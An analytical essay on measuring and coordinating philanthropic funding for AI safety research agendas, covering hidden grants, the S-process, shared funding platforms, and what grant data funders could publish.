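The most common mistake with a funding map is to read "no public funding found" as "unfunded". Suppose 50 of 100 research agendas have funding, and public records show 70% of those 50. Then 35 agendas appear in the records and 65 don't. Of those 65, 50 have no funding and 15 have funding that nobody published. An agenda with no record therefore has about a 23% chance of having funding (15 ÷ 65).

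If the records show only 40% of the funded agendas, 30 of them are missing, and the chance rises to 38% (30 ÷ 80). In general:

chance of funding despite no record = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Here p is the share of all agendas that have funding, and d is the share of funded agendas that appear in the records.

| Agendas with funding (p) | Chance if records show 70% | Chance if records show 40% |
|---|---|---|
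| 20% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 23% | 38% |
| 80% | 55% | 71% |

For an agenda on a public list, the bottom row is probably the most realistic. The Shallow Review lists an agenda because somebody works on it, and most people who do research for long are paid for it, so a blank funding entry there is weak evidence that the agenda lacks funding. The top row fits a research idea that nobody seems to be pursuing.

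The record can also include a smaller share of agendas than of money, because general support grants rarely name an agenda. But an agenda with several grants will probably appear at least once. If each grant independently has a 70% chance of appearing under a recognisable label, the chance that all three of an agenda's grants are hidden is only about 3%. Hidden funding is mostly a problem for agendas with one or two backers, which are the ones that look most like gaps.

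### Received, usable and counterfactual funding

Even a complete record of past grants wouldn't tell a funder where to give next. Funding maps tend to blur three different amounts:

- Received funding is what funders have already given to an agenda.
- Usable funding is what its researchers could spend well now, with the people and ideas available.
- Counterfactual funding is what other funders would give if this one gave nothing.

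The gap a new grant could fill is roughly

gap = usable funding − unspent money already received − counterfactual funding

Grant data shows only how much funding an agenda has received, not how much of it is unspent. How much the agenda could use depends on researchers' plans and on whom they could hire. How much it would receive without the funder's grant depends on decisions that other funders haven't made yet.

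Suppose three research agendas each received $200,000 last year. The first has good researchers who turned down strong job applicants for lack of money. Researchers on the second applied to five funders, all of whom thought the idea wouldn't work. Several funders would pay $5 million for the third, but only two people in the world know how to do the research. The three agendas look identical in a grants database, partly because funders rarely publish rejections.

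A shortage of people seems common. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending. But Favaloro also said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. In September 2026 the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Money alone won't fill a gap like that, because somebody also has to recruit or train the people to do the work.

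Some good projects also go without money because no grantmaker has time to look at them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. If they gave out the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each would handle an average of $31 million to $62 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers, though 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which is hiring grantmakers.

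According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving has received no good applications for many critical gaps. It now puts more effort into headhunting people to fill them. This takes far more staff time per dollar than its other grantmaking, so it closed a call for proposals to free up that time. A smaller funder could read the kind of unsolicited proposals that used to go to that call.

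The difference between available and usable money could grow. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled what might happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders turned some of their shares into donations. In the central scenario, $6.84 billion is available for AI safety in 2028 but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well, and the field's capacity doesn't catch up until 2033. The dates and amounts are mostly assumptions. The model has only $0.41 billion going to AI safety in 2027, while Coefficient Giving alone expects to give more than that in 2026, under a broader definition. But if anything like this happens, agendas will lack researchers much more often than they lack donors.

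Counterfactual funding matters most when a larger funder is willing to cover whatever an organisation lacks. Suppose a team needs $1 million and Good Ventures would pay all of it. If another donor gives $400,000, Good Ventures pays $600,000 and the team still has $1 million. The donor has in effect given $400,000 to whatever Good Ventures funds next. A team that Good Ventures won't fund would have been $400,000 better off. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recent SFF evaluator, argues that SFF's evaluators pay too little attention to this. The evaluator also says Good Ventures is often happy for donors with more freedom to skip grantees it fully funds and support good projects that Good Ventures can't.

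Future funding is harder to predict because several large donors depend on the same industry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and AI company employees do. Chen also asks how likely the value or revenue of the leading AI companies is to fall drastically, for example by 80%, within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher.

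If an agenda has four funders and each has an independent 10% chance of stopping, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 10,000. That rises to 1 in 10 if all four would stop in the same crash and the crash has a 10% chance of happening. Another comment on Chen's draft was partly right to suggest that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. But a research team that breaks up during a crash can take years to rebuild, so a donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI could do a lot of good by keeping some money back for that situation.

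### Checks before making a grant

Applicants know most about their own finances, so a funder should ask them for their full budget, cash in hand, current funders and pending requests. The funder can also ask what they would do with half the money, twice as much, or none.

Suppose a team could use $1 million next year. It has $400,000 and has asked another funder for $500,000, with a 60% chance of success. The team will be short by $100,000 if that request succeeds and by $600,000 if it fails, for an average of $300,000. A grant of $300,000 would be $200,000 too much in the first case and $300,000 too little in the second. It would be better to give $100,000 now and promise another $500,000 if the other funder says no.

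Applicants have a reason to exaggerate what they need, so the funder should also ask other funders privately. Other funders may know about unpublished grants, and they can explain why they turned an applicant down. In the opening example, 15 of the 65 agendas without a record had hidden funding. If private enquiries uncovered 12 of those 15, 53 agendas would still appear unfunded, and only 3 of them (about 6%) would have funding.

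A funder can roughly check for unrecorded funding by comparing a group's staff with its known grants. If a group lists eight full-time researchers, who would cost around $1.2 million a year, but has known grants of only $500,000 a year, it probably has other funding, or some of the eight are part-time or unpaid. Project lists can also show research topics that grant titles don't. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collected projects from four training programmes, including MATS, and labelled them by research theme. Counting projects by theme suggests what new researchers are moving into, which a general grant to MATS can't show, but trainees may choose a topic because it suits a short project.

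Funders should record each figure with the date of the grant and the date somebody last checked it. Where the split is uncertain, the figure should be a range. "$0.3M–$0.9M for 2025, checked 1 December 2026, one funder hasn't replied" is much more useful a year later than "$0.6M". The notes should distinguish between agendas confirmed to have no funding, agendas for which a search found none, and agendas nobody has looked up.

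### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a formal method for several people to decide on grants together, called the S-process, short for "simulation process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). SFF's 2025 round had twelve evaluators, called recommenders, in three groups.

Each recommender reads applications and gives each applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The curve slopes down because an organisation spends its first money on its best plans. The point where it reaches zero is the recommender's estimate of how much money the organisation can put to good use.

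A program then simulates the grants. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the program gives a small sum to whichever applicant the current recommender values most, taking into account what everyone has allocated so far. In the 2021 round each turn moved $1,000. In this simplified example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 each and move $100,000 per turn:

| Applicant | Value to Ana of the 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 | Value to Ben |
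|---|---|---|
| Interpretability team | 10, 8, 4 | 7, 5, 2 |
| Evaluations team | 6, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Theory group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3 |

1. Ana gives $100,000 to interpretability (10), and Ben gives $100,000 to theory (9).
2. Ana gives interpretability its second $100,000 (8). Ben gives theory its second (6), because the next $100,000 for interpretability is now worth only 2 to Ben.
3. Ana moves on to evaluations (6), and Ben gives theory its third $100,000 (3).

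Theory gets $300,000, interpretability $200,000 and evaluations $100,000. If Ben had decided alone, Ben would have given $100,000 to interpretability, where Ben values the first $100,000 at 7. But Ana was already paying for the first $200,000, so Ben's money would have added a third $100,000, which Ben values at 2. The simulation prevents this mistake by showing each recommender what the others would fund anyway.

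The theory group gets the largest grant even though Ana thinks it is worthless. SFF intends this result. Its process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody finds acceptable. That makes it good at funding unusual agendas, but a single recommender's mistake can misdirect a lot of money.

After the first simulation, the recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss and then meet. They revise their curves until the last meeting. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders themselves, to decide how much money to allocate through each one. The funders can also adjust the final grants.

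The quality of the results depends on the quality of the curves. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that in the 2026 round, one experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of the curves after a colleague objected, though someone who thought they might be that recommender replied that the numbers had made more sense in context.

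Applicants can also influence the curves by asking for more. If the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use, the next dollar after $100,000 is worth 50% as much as the first for an applicant that could use $200,000, and 90% as much for one that could use $1 million. An organisation that describes ambitious plans can therefore get a larger grant even if its best work costs the same.

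Time is short too. In 2026, SFF asked recommenders to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50, and decisions were due five months after the deadline. In its reply to the criticism, SFF points out that faster advance grants had already provided over $8 million that spring, but it doesn't address the complaint that it can't coordinate well with other funders.

SFF has taken another programme's planned grants into account at least once. In late 2023, SFF and Lightspeed Grants considered many of the same applicants, and Tallinn was the main funder of both. Lightspeed fixed its amounts first, and SFF's recommenders used them as inputs. For example, they knew that FAR.AI was due to get $472,577 from Lightspeed when they settled on another $404,000. Lightspeed accounted for just over half of the $18.78 million that the two programmes recommended, so ignoring it could have led to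 a lot of overfunding.

### Shared applications and shared bills

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes the platform of that name, which extends this method to any number of funders, with a round every three months. Funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. The platform also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so those applicants didn't need to write new ones. According to the platform's website, the grants for the first round have been decided.

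Each funder or evaluator lists projects in order of priority and states how much each should get before the next one is funded. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $2 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $1 million wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller funder pays the last $50,000 alone. In total, the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller one about $83,300.

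On Lightcone Commons, funders can follow an evaluator's list instead of making their own, and the evaluator gets 2% of the money they direct. The fee pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend spending money when saving it might be better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is one of these evaluators, calls the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

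Funders can also coordinate without a platform. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a joint call with Macroscopic for about $10 million of policy work. Applicants submit a single application, which should take under an hour.

### Copying and waiting

Sharing opinions can make funders less independent. Suppose three funders each judge a project correctly 70% of the time. If they judge it separately and follow the majority, they will be right about 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, they will be right only 70% of the time, but the project will appear to have three separate endorsements or rejections. Funders can reduce this problem by writing down their own views before reading anyone else's.

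Separate funding programmes may also rely on the same people. Mowshowitz has been a recommender for SFF four times, and Tallinn and Moskovitz both put money into SFF's 2026 round and the first round of Lightcone Commons. Rejections from two programmes may therefore be weaker evidence against a project than they appear.

Knowing about other funders can also lead each of them to wait. Suppose a project costs $100,000, two funders each value it at $150,000, and either could pay for it. A funder gains $50,000 in value by paying, or $150,000 by waiting if the other pays and nothing otherwise, so waiting looks better whenever the chance of the other paying is more than one in three. If each funder pays with a one-in-three probability, nobody pays 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3), even though both want the project to happen.

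Splitting the cost helps, because each funder can get the project funded for $50,000. But a funder could still leave the project off its list and hope the other pays the full amount. Lightcone Commons limits this by letting everyone respond when a funder changes its list, and by completing a round only when all the funders approve their final grants. If they keep changing their lists in response to each other, Habryka will try to arrange a compromise or remove a funder. This should work for a few funders who meet every three months, but it can't stop a large funder outside the platform from waiting to see what the others do.

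The promise to pay $500,000 if another funder says no creates the same problem. If the other funder hears about it, that funder can say no knowing the $500,000 will be paid anyway. It is safer to agree on a split with that funder, or to keep the promise private until that funder has decided.

### Asking researchers what needs money

Grantmakers' views of how many good opportunities exist can change a lot. As an SFF recommender in 2021, Mowshowitz saw few great ones, but he reported many in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. Surveys of researchers measure need without relying on grant records or on who applied.

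For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant how much solving the area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress, which is close to asking whether the area could put more funding to use. They multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25, and six of the top ten areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities.

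One more rating could change the exact ranking. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have fallen to about 19.1, and it would have dropped from first to joint fourth. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.7 from nine people, so its high rating is better supported. The researchers mostly invited people who had published in the areas on the list and encouraged them to rate only what they knew, so many were probably rating their own field. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

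The survey also identifies areas that need a lot of money. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve, including protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and mechanistic work on how models reason. A small funder who adds $500,000 to one of these areas might achieve little, even if the area is badly short of money.

A high score doesn't show that an area lacks funding, because the survey didn't measure current spending. Its report calls tests for dangerous capabilities underfunded. But respondents answered between December 2024 and March 2025, just after a year in which Open Philanthropy put most of its recorded technical grants into evaluations. Those tests could still deserve more money, but a funder would have to compare the ratings with recent grants to find out.

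Research on interactions between AI systems is a better candidate for a gap. It ranked consistently high in the survey, and the 2024 study of company publications found no papers on it. Macroscopic lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its priorities but publishes little about its individual grants, so a funder should ask Macroscopic before concluding that nobody pays for this research.

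## What could funders publish, and what would it cost them?

Most of the difficulties in tracing grants come from a few missing facts that the funder or the recipient already knows and that would fit on one row of a spreadsheet. For example, if Macroscopic published what it pays for, others wouldn't each have to ask it privately.

### A minimal grant record

Here is such a row, turned on its side, for an invented grant from the Cedar Foundation to the Larch Institute:

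| Field | Entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Grant identifier | CEDAR-2026-041 | Recognising the same grant in two databases, or after someone edits it |
| Recipient | Larch Institute, with its charity number | Telling Larch apart from any charity that handles its money |
| Amount | 1,200,000 | Adding the grant to a total |
| Currency | Pounds sterling | Converting every grant in the same way |
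| Start and end | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2028 | Spreading the money over the right years |
| Stage | Committed, with £300,000 paid by 1 December 2026 | Keeping promises separate from payments |
| Source fund | Cedar's AI fund, from donor D3 | Seeing when two grants come from the same donor, even an anonymous one |
| General support | Yes | Knowing that Larch can change its plans |
| Estimated shares | Interpretability 50%, evaluations 30%, training 20%, each give or take 10 points | Dividing the money between agendas |

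The shares make the biggest difference. They narrow the estimate of interpretability funding from between nothing and £1.2 million to between £480,000 and £720,000, a range one fifth as wide. The dates show that three of the grant's 24 months fall in 2026, which puts £75,000 of the £600,000 middle estimate in that year.

Larch should estimate the shares, since Cedar doesn't know how Larch's researchers spend their time. For general support, the most sensible estimate is the split of Larch's whole budget. Larch could calculate this split once a year from staff time and computing bills, then send the same figures to all its funders.

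The record still can't show what Larch would have done without the grant, or settle whether evaluations count as safety research. It also doesn't cover what companies spend on their own researchers.

### What happens when fields are optional

British funders already have a shared format for grant data. Fran Perrin founded 360Giving, a charity that helps grantmakers publish their grants. She argued that donors and fundraisers waste a lot of effort because they can't easily see who is funding what (*2022 Shirley Lecture Speech by Fran Perrin*).

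A funder usually lists one grant per row in a spreadsheet, and GrantNav, a public search tool, combines the data from different funders. 360Giving's *Reference* requires ten fields: a grant identifier, title, description, currency, amount and award date, plus the name and identifier of both the funder and the recipient. The British government recommends the same format in its *Data standard for grant making*.

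Planned dates and the amount paid so far are optional, and many funders leave them out. 360Giving's *Method & Data* reports that the charity's first analysis of grantmaking across the UK had the length of only about 35% of grants. 360Giving's *Distribution by country and region* explains that an attempt to map Covid grants by region failed because some funders didn't publish at all and others skipped the optional location fields. AI safety funders should make start and end dates compulsory, since a multi-year grant is hard to interpret without them.

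Regranting caused double counting here too. 360Giving warned that £1 million could look like £2 million, and has since added a field that marks money meant for regranting. Its *Guide to regranting* lists seven codes for different arrangements. Only the original donor fills in the field, so the money goes unmarked if that donor doesn't publish.

Cedar's record needs a similar field, preferably with an amount. A "yes" alone wouldn't show how much an organisation like BlueDot Impact regrants, because it spends some of its general support on courses and regrants some of it. The record should also require a description, as 360Giving does. One sentence about the work would let analysts re-sort old grants when they change their categories.

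360Giving's bigger weakness is that most funders don't use it. Roughly 300 published data in 2024–25 (360Giving, 2025). *UK grantmaking rises above £24bn, research estimates* (Civil Society, 2026) reports on research covering more than 14,000 British funders, so about 2% published data, though those 300 may account for a much larger share of the money. A voluntary standard could work better in AI safety because a few funders provide most of the money. If Coefficient Giving alone adopted one, the standard would cover about 70% of the philanthropic money in Manifund's 2025 table.

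### What to do with general support

Researchers who track money for neglected diseases, such as malaria and leprosy, also have to deal with general support. Their survey, G-FINDER, has run every year since 2008. It now goes to more than 900 organisations in about 60 countries, according to Impact Global Health's *FAQs*. Impact Global Health, the nonprofit that runs the survey, was called Policy Cures Research until October 2024.

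According to Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER*, funders and recipients list each grant separately, choosing a disease, a type of product and a stage of research from fixed lists. They count only money that has changed hands, not promises. Software then matches funders' reported payments with recipients' reported receipts, and staff contact both parties when the reports disagree. An analyst could make the same check for FAR.AI by comparing its tax return with its funders' lists, but G-FINDER does it for its whole field.

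When a funder gives unrestricted money to an organisation that works on several diseases, G-FINDER reports the money on a separate line as core funding instead of estimating each disease's share. This avoids false precision and loses little accuracy, because core funding has always been less than 10% of the total.

The same rule would work badly for AI safety. Almost all the 2025 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) were general support, so most of its money for organisations with several agendas, such as FAR.AI, would go on the separate line. Mixed-purpose funding is a large part of this field, so funders need the recipients' estimated shares.

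G-FINDER's totals also depend on who replies. Reported funding for neglected diseases fell by $29 million in 2023, to $4.17 billion, but Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts the fall at $70 million after adjusting for new participants. An analyst comparing two years of AI safety funding should make the same adjustment by counting only funders with data for both. The survey's report on 2023 came out in January 2025, which would be a long wait in a field where the largest funder expects its giving to nearly triple in a year.

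G-FINDER's method for companies is more promising. Companies enter their staff numbers, salaries and direct project costs, and G-FINDER publishes only combined totals, which in 2023 were $541 million for large drug companies and $78 million for small ones. AI companies could report safety spending in the same way, with computing as a separate item. However, combined totals would hide less about each company's spending, because so few companies train the most advanced models. If only two took part, each could find the other's spending by subtracting its own from the total.

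### How much of a mixed project to count

Governments face a similar problem when they report how much of their foreign aid helps with climate change. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks them to label each project with a Rio marker. Climate is a "principal" aim if it is fundamental to the project's design, and a "significant" aim if the project explicitly includes it among other aims. A third label means someone checked the project and found no climate aim.

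These labels are easy to apply, but they don't record amounts of money. The OECD calls them descriptive rather than strictly quantitative, since each applies to a whole project, including the parts that have little to do with climate. To produce totals, countries have to choose what percentage of a project's cost to count, and the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) shows how much their choices differ. Nearly all the countries with fixed percentages count the full cost when climate is a project's principal aim, but when it is only a significant aim, a $10 million project adds $3 million to Canada's total, $5 million to Germany's and $10 million to Poland's.

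*The Climate Finance Files Methodology*, by the campaign group ONE, uses 40% for every country so that countries can be compared, but calls the figure "quite arbitrary". French data suggest it may be too high. France's development agency first estimates a percentage for each project, then derives the label from it. Its most common estimates for projects with a significant climate aim are 22% and 23%, while other French agencies count 40%. The agencies may fund different kinds of project, but a fixed 40% could still be almost double what project-by-project estimates would give.

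Labels can also make growth look larger than it was. Using the 40% rule, Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* finds that climate aid rose about fivefold between 2009 and 2022, from $4.5 billion to $22.4 billion. But governments hadn't checked whether another $37.4 billion of aid in 2009 had climate aims, and by 2021 the unchecked amount had fallen to $4.0 billion. If a tenth of the unchecked aid in 2009 was for climate, the total that year was $8.2 billion and the increase was less than threefold.

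AI safety funders could make the same mistake by labelling more of their grants each year. They should record "nobody has checked" separately from "0%", and publish shares as percentages instead of words like "significant". When a programme can't predict its shares, funders can copy Denmark, which waits for some programmes to report what they did and then calculates the climate percentage. MATS could do this after each group of scholars chooses its projects.

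Governments also have a reason to apply these labels broadly, because rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance. Development Initiatives argues that subjective judgements have made reporting much looser over time. An AI company that wanted to look responsible would have a similar reason to label more of its work as safety research, so its figures would need an outside check.

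### Grant numbers in papers

A grant identifier becomes more useful if researchers print it in their papers' acknowledgements, as medical researchers often do with award numbers. Readers could then use an identifier such as CEDAR-2026-041 to look up the grant behind a paper or to find other papers the grant supported. This would help most with general support, where the papers may be the best public evidence of what the money paid for.

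Funders could ask grantees to name their grants in the papers they publish. This would add only a line of text to each paper, but it wouldn't show how much each grant contributed. Papers also appear long after the money is given, so they can improve estimates for past years but not for the current year. Databases that link grants to papers have gaps too. Dimensions' *Why are there no grants from some research funders?* says that the Dimensions database still lacks many funders.

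360Giving warns that some funders use grant numbers to give recipients access to assessment or reporting systems. Those funders should create a new number for each grant they publish.

### Testing the reasons for secrecy

The most serious reason for not publishing a grant is that doing so could endanger the recipient. Tom Walker and Fieke Jansen looked for evidence of this among human rights groups, which face much greater risks than most AI researchers. In *Responsible data considerations for sharing human rights data*, they found no documented case of anyone physically targeting a grantee as a direct result of a funder's published data. They add that such a link would be hard to prove, so harm may have happened without anyone recording the cause.

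Legal pressure on recipients is easier to document. In 2015 India cancelled the registrations of almost 9,000 organisations that had received foreign money. Walker and Jansen use this example to show how data that seemed harmless when it was published could become sensitive later, though they don't claim that published grant data led to the cancellations. A public grant poses little risk to an interpretability researcher in California, but it might be dangerous for one in China with American funding. The funder can leave out that researcher's name and still publish the amount and agenda.

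Privacy also justifies removing names, though this makes grants harder to analyze. 360Giving expects funders to keep individual recipients anonymous but has them give each person a code. If the Long-Term Future Fund had done this, an analyst could have seen that its grants to Alexander Turner went to the same person without knowing Turner's name. But the protection is weak when few people work on a subject. Anyone in the field who saw a large grant for shard theory would probably guess that it was Turner's. NSW Government's *De-identify grant recipients for privacy* similarly warns that in small towns, the place and amount can help identify a recipient. For a grant like Turner's, funders could avoid this problem by publishing a broader category, such as "alignment theory".

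Badly worded descriptions can also cause harm. In 2011 the Oak Foundation accidentally published descriptions written for internal use, and a blogger called them "ambiguous and inflammatory". Recipients now approve Oak's descriptions before publication. Their review takes time, but a spreadsheet with one plain sentence per grant gives them much less to check than a page of reasoning.

Staff time is probably a weaker objection to publishing the extra fields than it seems. Coefficient Giving's two relevant funds list 232 grants for 2025. If filling in the fields took half an hour per grant, one person could complete all 232 in about three weeks. At $100 an hour, this would cost $11,600, or 0.003% of the money those funds gave.

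Recording grants costs a larger share of the money when the grants are small. The LTFF made 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Spending the same half hour on each would have cost $16,350, or 0.13% of the money. That is still a small share, but it is more than 40 times Coefficient Giving's. Funders could reasonably use a shorter record, without estimated shares, for grants under $50,000.

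### How critics have used funding data

Funders also worry that critics will use their data against them, and they have had good reason to since October 2025. That month, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately accused some AI safety advocates of serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics of the industry.

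In November Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", citing Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research on who funds AI safety groups. As evidence of the campaign's influence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the poll can't show that donations caused the gap. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks.

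Journalists have taken an interest too. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* discusses Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy as likely channels for the fortunes people are making from AI. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, October 2026) described plans by the Tarbell Center, which is close to the AI safety movement, to pay for news coverage of AI.

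People who favour secrecy can point out that Sacks relied on a map of donors and recipients, and that more complete records would make the next one easier to draw. A small research group may also have nobody to answer reporters' questions, and could lose partners or job applicants if a senior official attacked its funder.

People who favour disclosure can cite the same events. Sacks treated the $1 billion as money for propaganda, but Open Philanthropy had also paid for technical research. Nobody could quickly show how much went to each, because no public record divides the money that way. Secrecy can also make ordinary grants look suspicious once a reporter finds them. Readers of news that Tarbell funds have a legitimate interest in knowing who funds Tarbell. SFF's public list gives them some of this information, including a recommendation of $783,000 for the centre in 2025.

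Incomplete information also misleads friendly readers. *lukeprog's Quick takes*, written by a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, describes a growing number of misconceptions among effective altruists about which AI work Open Philanthropy funded and why.

The case for disclosure seems stronger for technical research than for advocacy. Critics already know who the main donors are, so hiding new grants wouldn't undermine their argument. If funders clearly separated research grants from advocacy grants, a careful reporter could check that argument, though someone who only wanted a large number could still quote the total. Disclosure poses a greater risk to advocacy groups, because a new grant can reveal their plans to opponents. A funder could publish its technical grants promptly and hold back some advocacy grants until a campaign ends.

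### Publishing part of the record

Funders can also partly disclose sensitive grants, most simply by publishing how many they left off their list and the total amount. The LTFF did this when it reported that 52 unnamed grantees had received $1.41 million. Suppose a funder lists $90 million in grants, of which up to $10 million might be for interpretability, and says it left another $5 million off the list. An analyst can then conclude that interpretability received at most $15 million from that funder. Without the $5 million figure, the analyst couldn't set an upper limit.

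The funder should also explain what it leaves out. Organisations that publish aid data under the IATI standard have to explain their omissions in a public exclusion policy. Walker and Jansen found that some of these policies were specific, others were vague and some funders had none. They also point out that a subject can look underfunded because several funders have deliberately left it out of the data. A short note such as "we withhold data on grants in these three countries" would warn other funders not to mistake missing data for a lack of funding.

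Delayed release protects a campaign or an unannounced project, but it makes the data less useful for current decisions. A fixed delay is much better than an unpredictable one. If a funder always publishes after six months, an analyst in January can compare complete data for the first half of last year and the first half of the year before. If delays range from one month to twelve, the analyst can't tell whether funding fell or some grants haven't been published yet.

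Funders could publish the total they give to each research agenda without naming recipients. These totals would give funders most of what they need to compare agendas, and would hide recipients well when an agenda has many. When only one group works on an agenda, the total would reveal that group's grant, so the funder should combine that agenda with another small one. Without names, outsiders would have to trust how the funder sorted grants into agendas, and they couldn't check for double counting because they couldn't see which recipients regrant their money.

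Funders could send full records in confidence to an independent organisation they trust, which would match the records, remove duplicates and publish only the totals. Manifund accepts lists of grants for its Trace database, but it publishes the full dataset, so an organisation handling confidential grants would need different rules. That organisation would also need protection against leaks and enough money to operate for years.

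Coefficient Giving is the obvious source of that money, which raises a question of independence. There is a precedent in G-FINDER, which the Gates Foundation has paid for since the survey began. In 2023 the foundation also gave 83% of the philanthropic money the survey counted. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, has given general support to the organisation that runs G-FINDER, so it has already helped pay for this kind of record in another field. An AI safety version could start with about 20 funders and their largest recipients, which one or two people could probably manage.

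On Manifund's own platform, the public record comes first. For example, the pitch for the 2024 Shallow Review already showed what each budget would buy, so nobody had to write this up later for a database.

Public proposals work less well for people who need privacy, and they may discourage honest criticism of an applicant. Leaving out names, however, removes much of the information. In its advice on choosing regrantors, Manifund recommends that donors "fund people, not projects", and readers would learn very little from an anonymous entry for a grant made that way. Most LTFF grantees accepted publicity, which suggests making grants public by default and letting recipients opt out.

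### Where to start

Every funder should begin with a yearly statement of how much it gave, how much of that it has published, how much it is withholding and how much it hasn't added yet. Writing one might take a day. A statement from Coefficient Giving would have shown whether any of its 2025 grants were missing from its lists, and users in 2026 would have known that at least $240 million hadn't appeared.

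Funders should next publish each grant's start and end dates, its stage, and the amount meant for regranting. They generally have these facts in their grant agreements, so publishing them takes little more than copying. This would prevent most of the errors that come from adding promised money to money already paid, counting regrants twice, or counting a three-year grant in a single year.

Estimated shares take more work, so funders should ask their largest recipients first. If FAR.AI divided its $28.7 million grant by agenda, the breakdown would cover about as much money as all of SFF's AI recommendations for 2025. Coefficient Giving made the grant, so it could ask for this breakdown in FAR.AI's next report. A small funder could ask for the same information, but FAR.AI might not have time to reply.

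A compiler who collects spending data in confidence would cost the most, and would be worth the expense mainly if AI companies took part. Philanthropic funders can fix most of their own records without one, but companies are unlikely to publish how much they spend on each safety research agenda.
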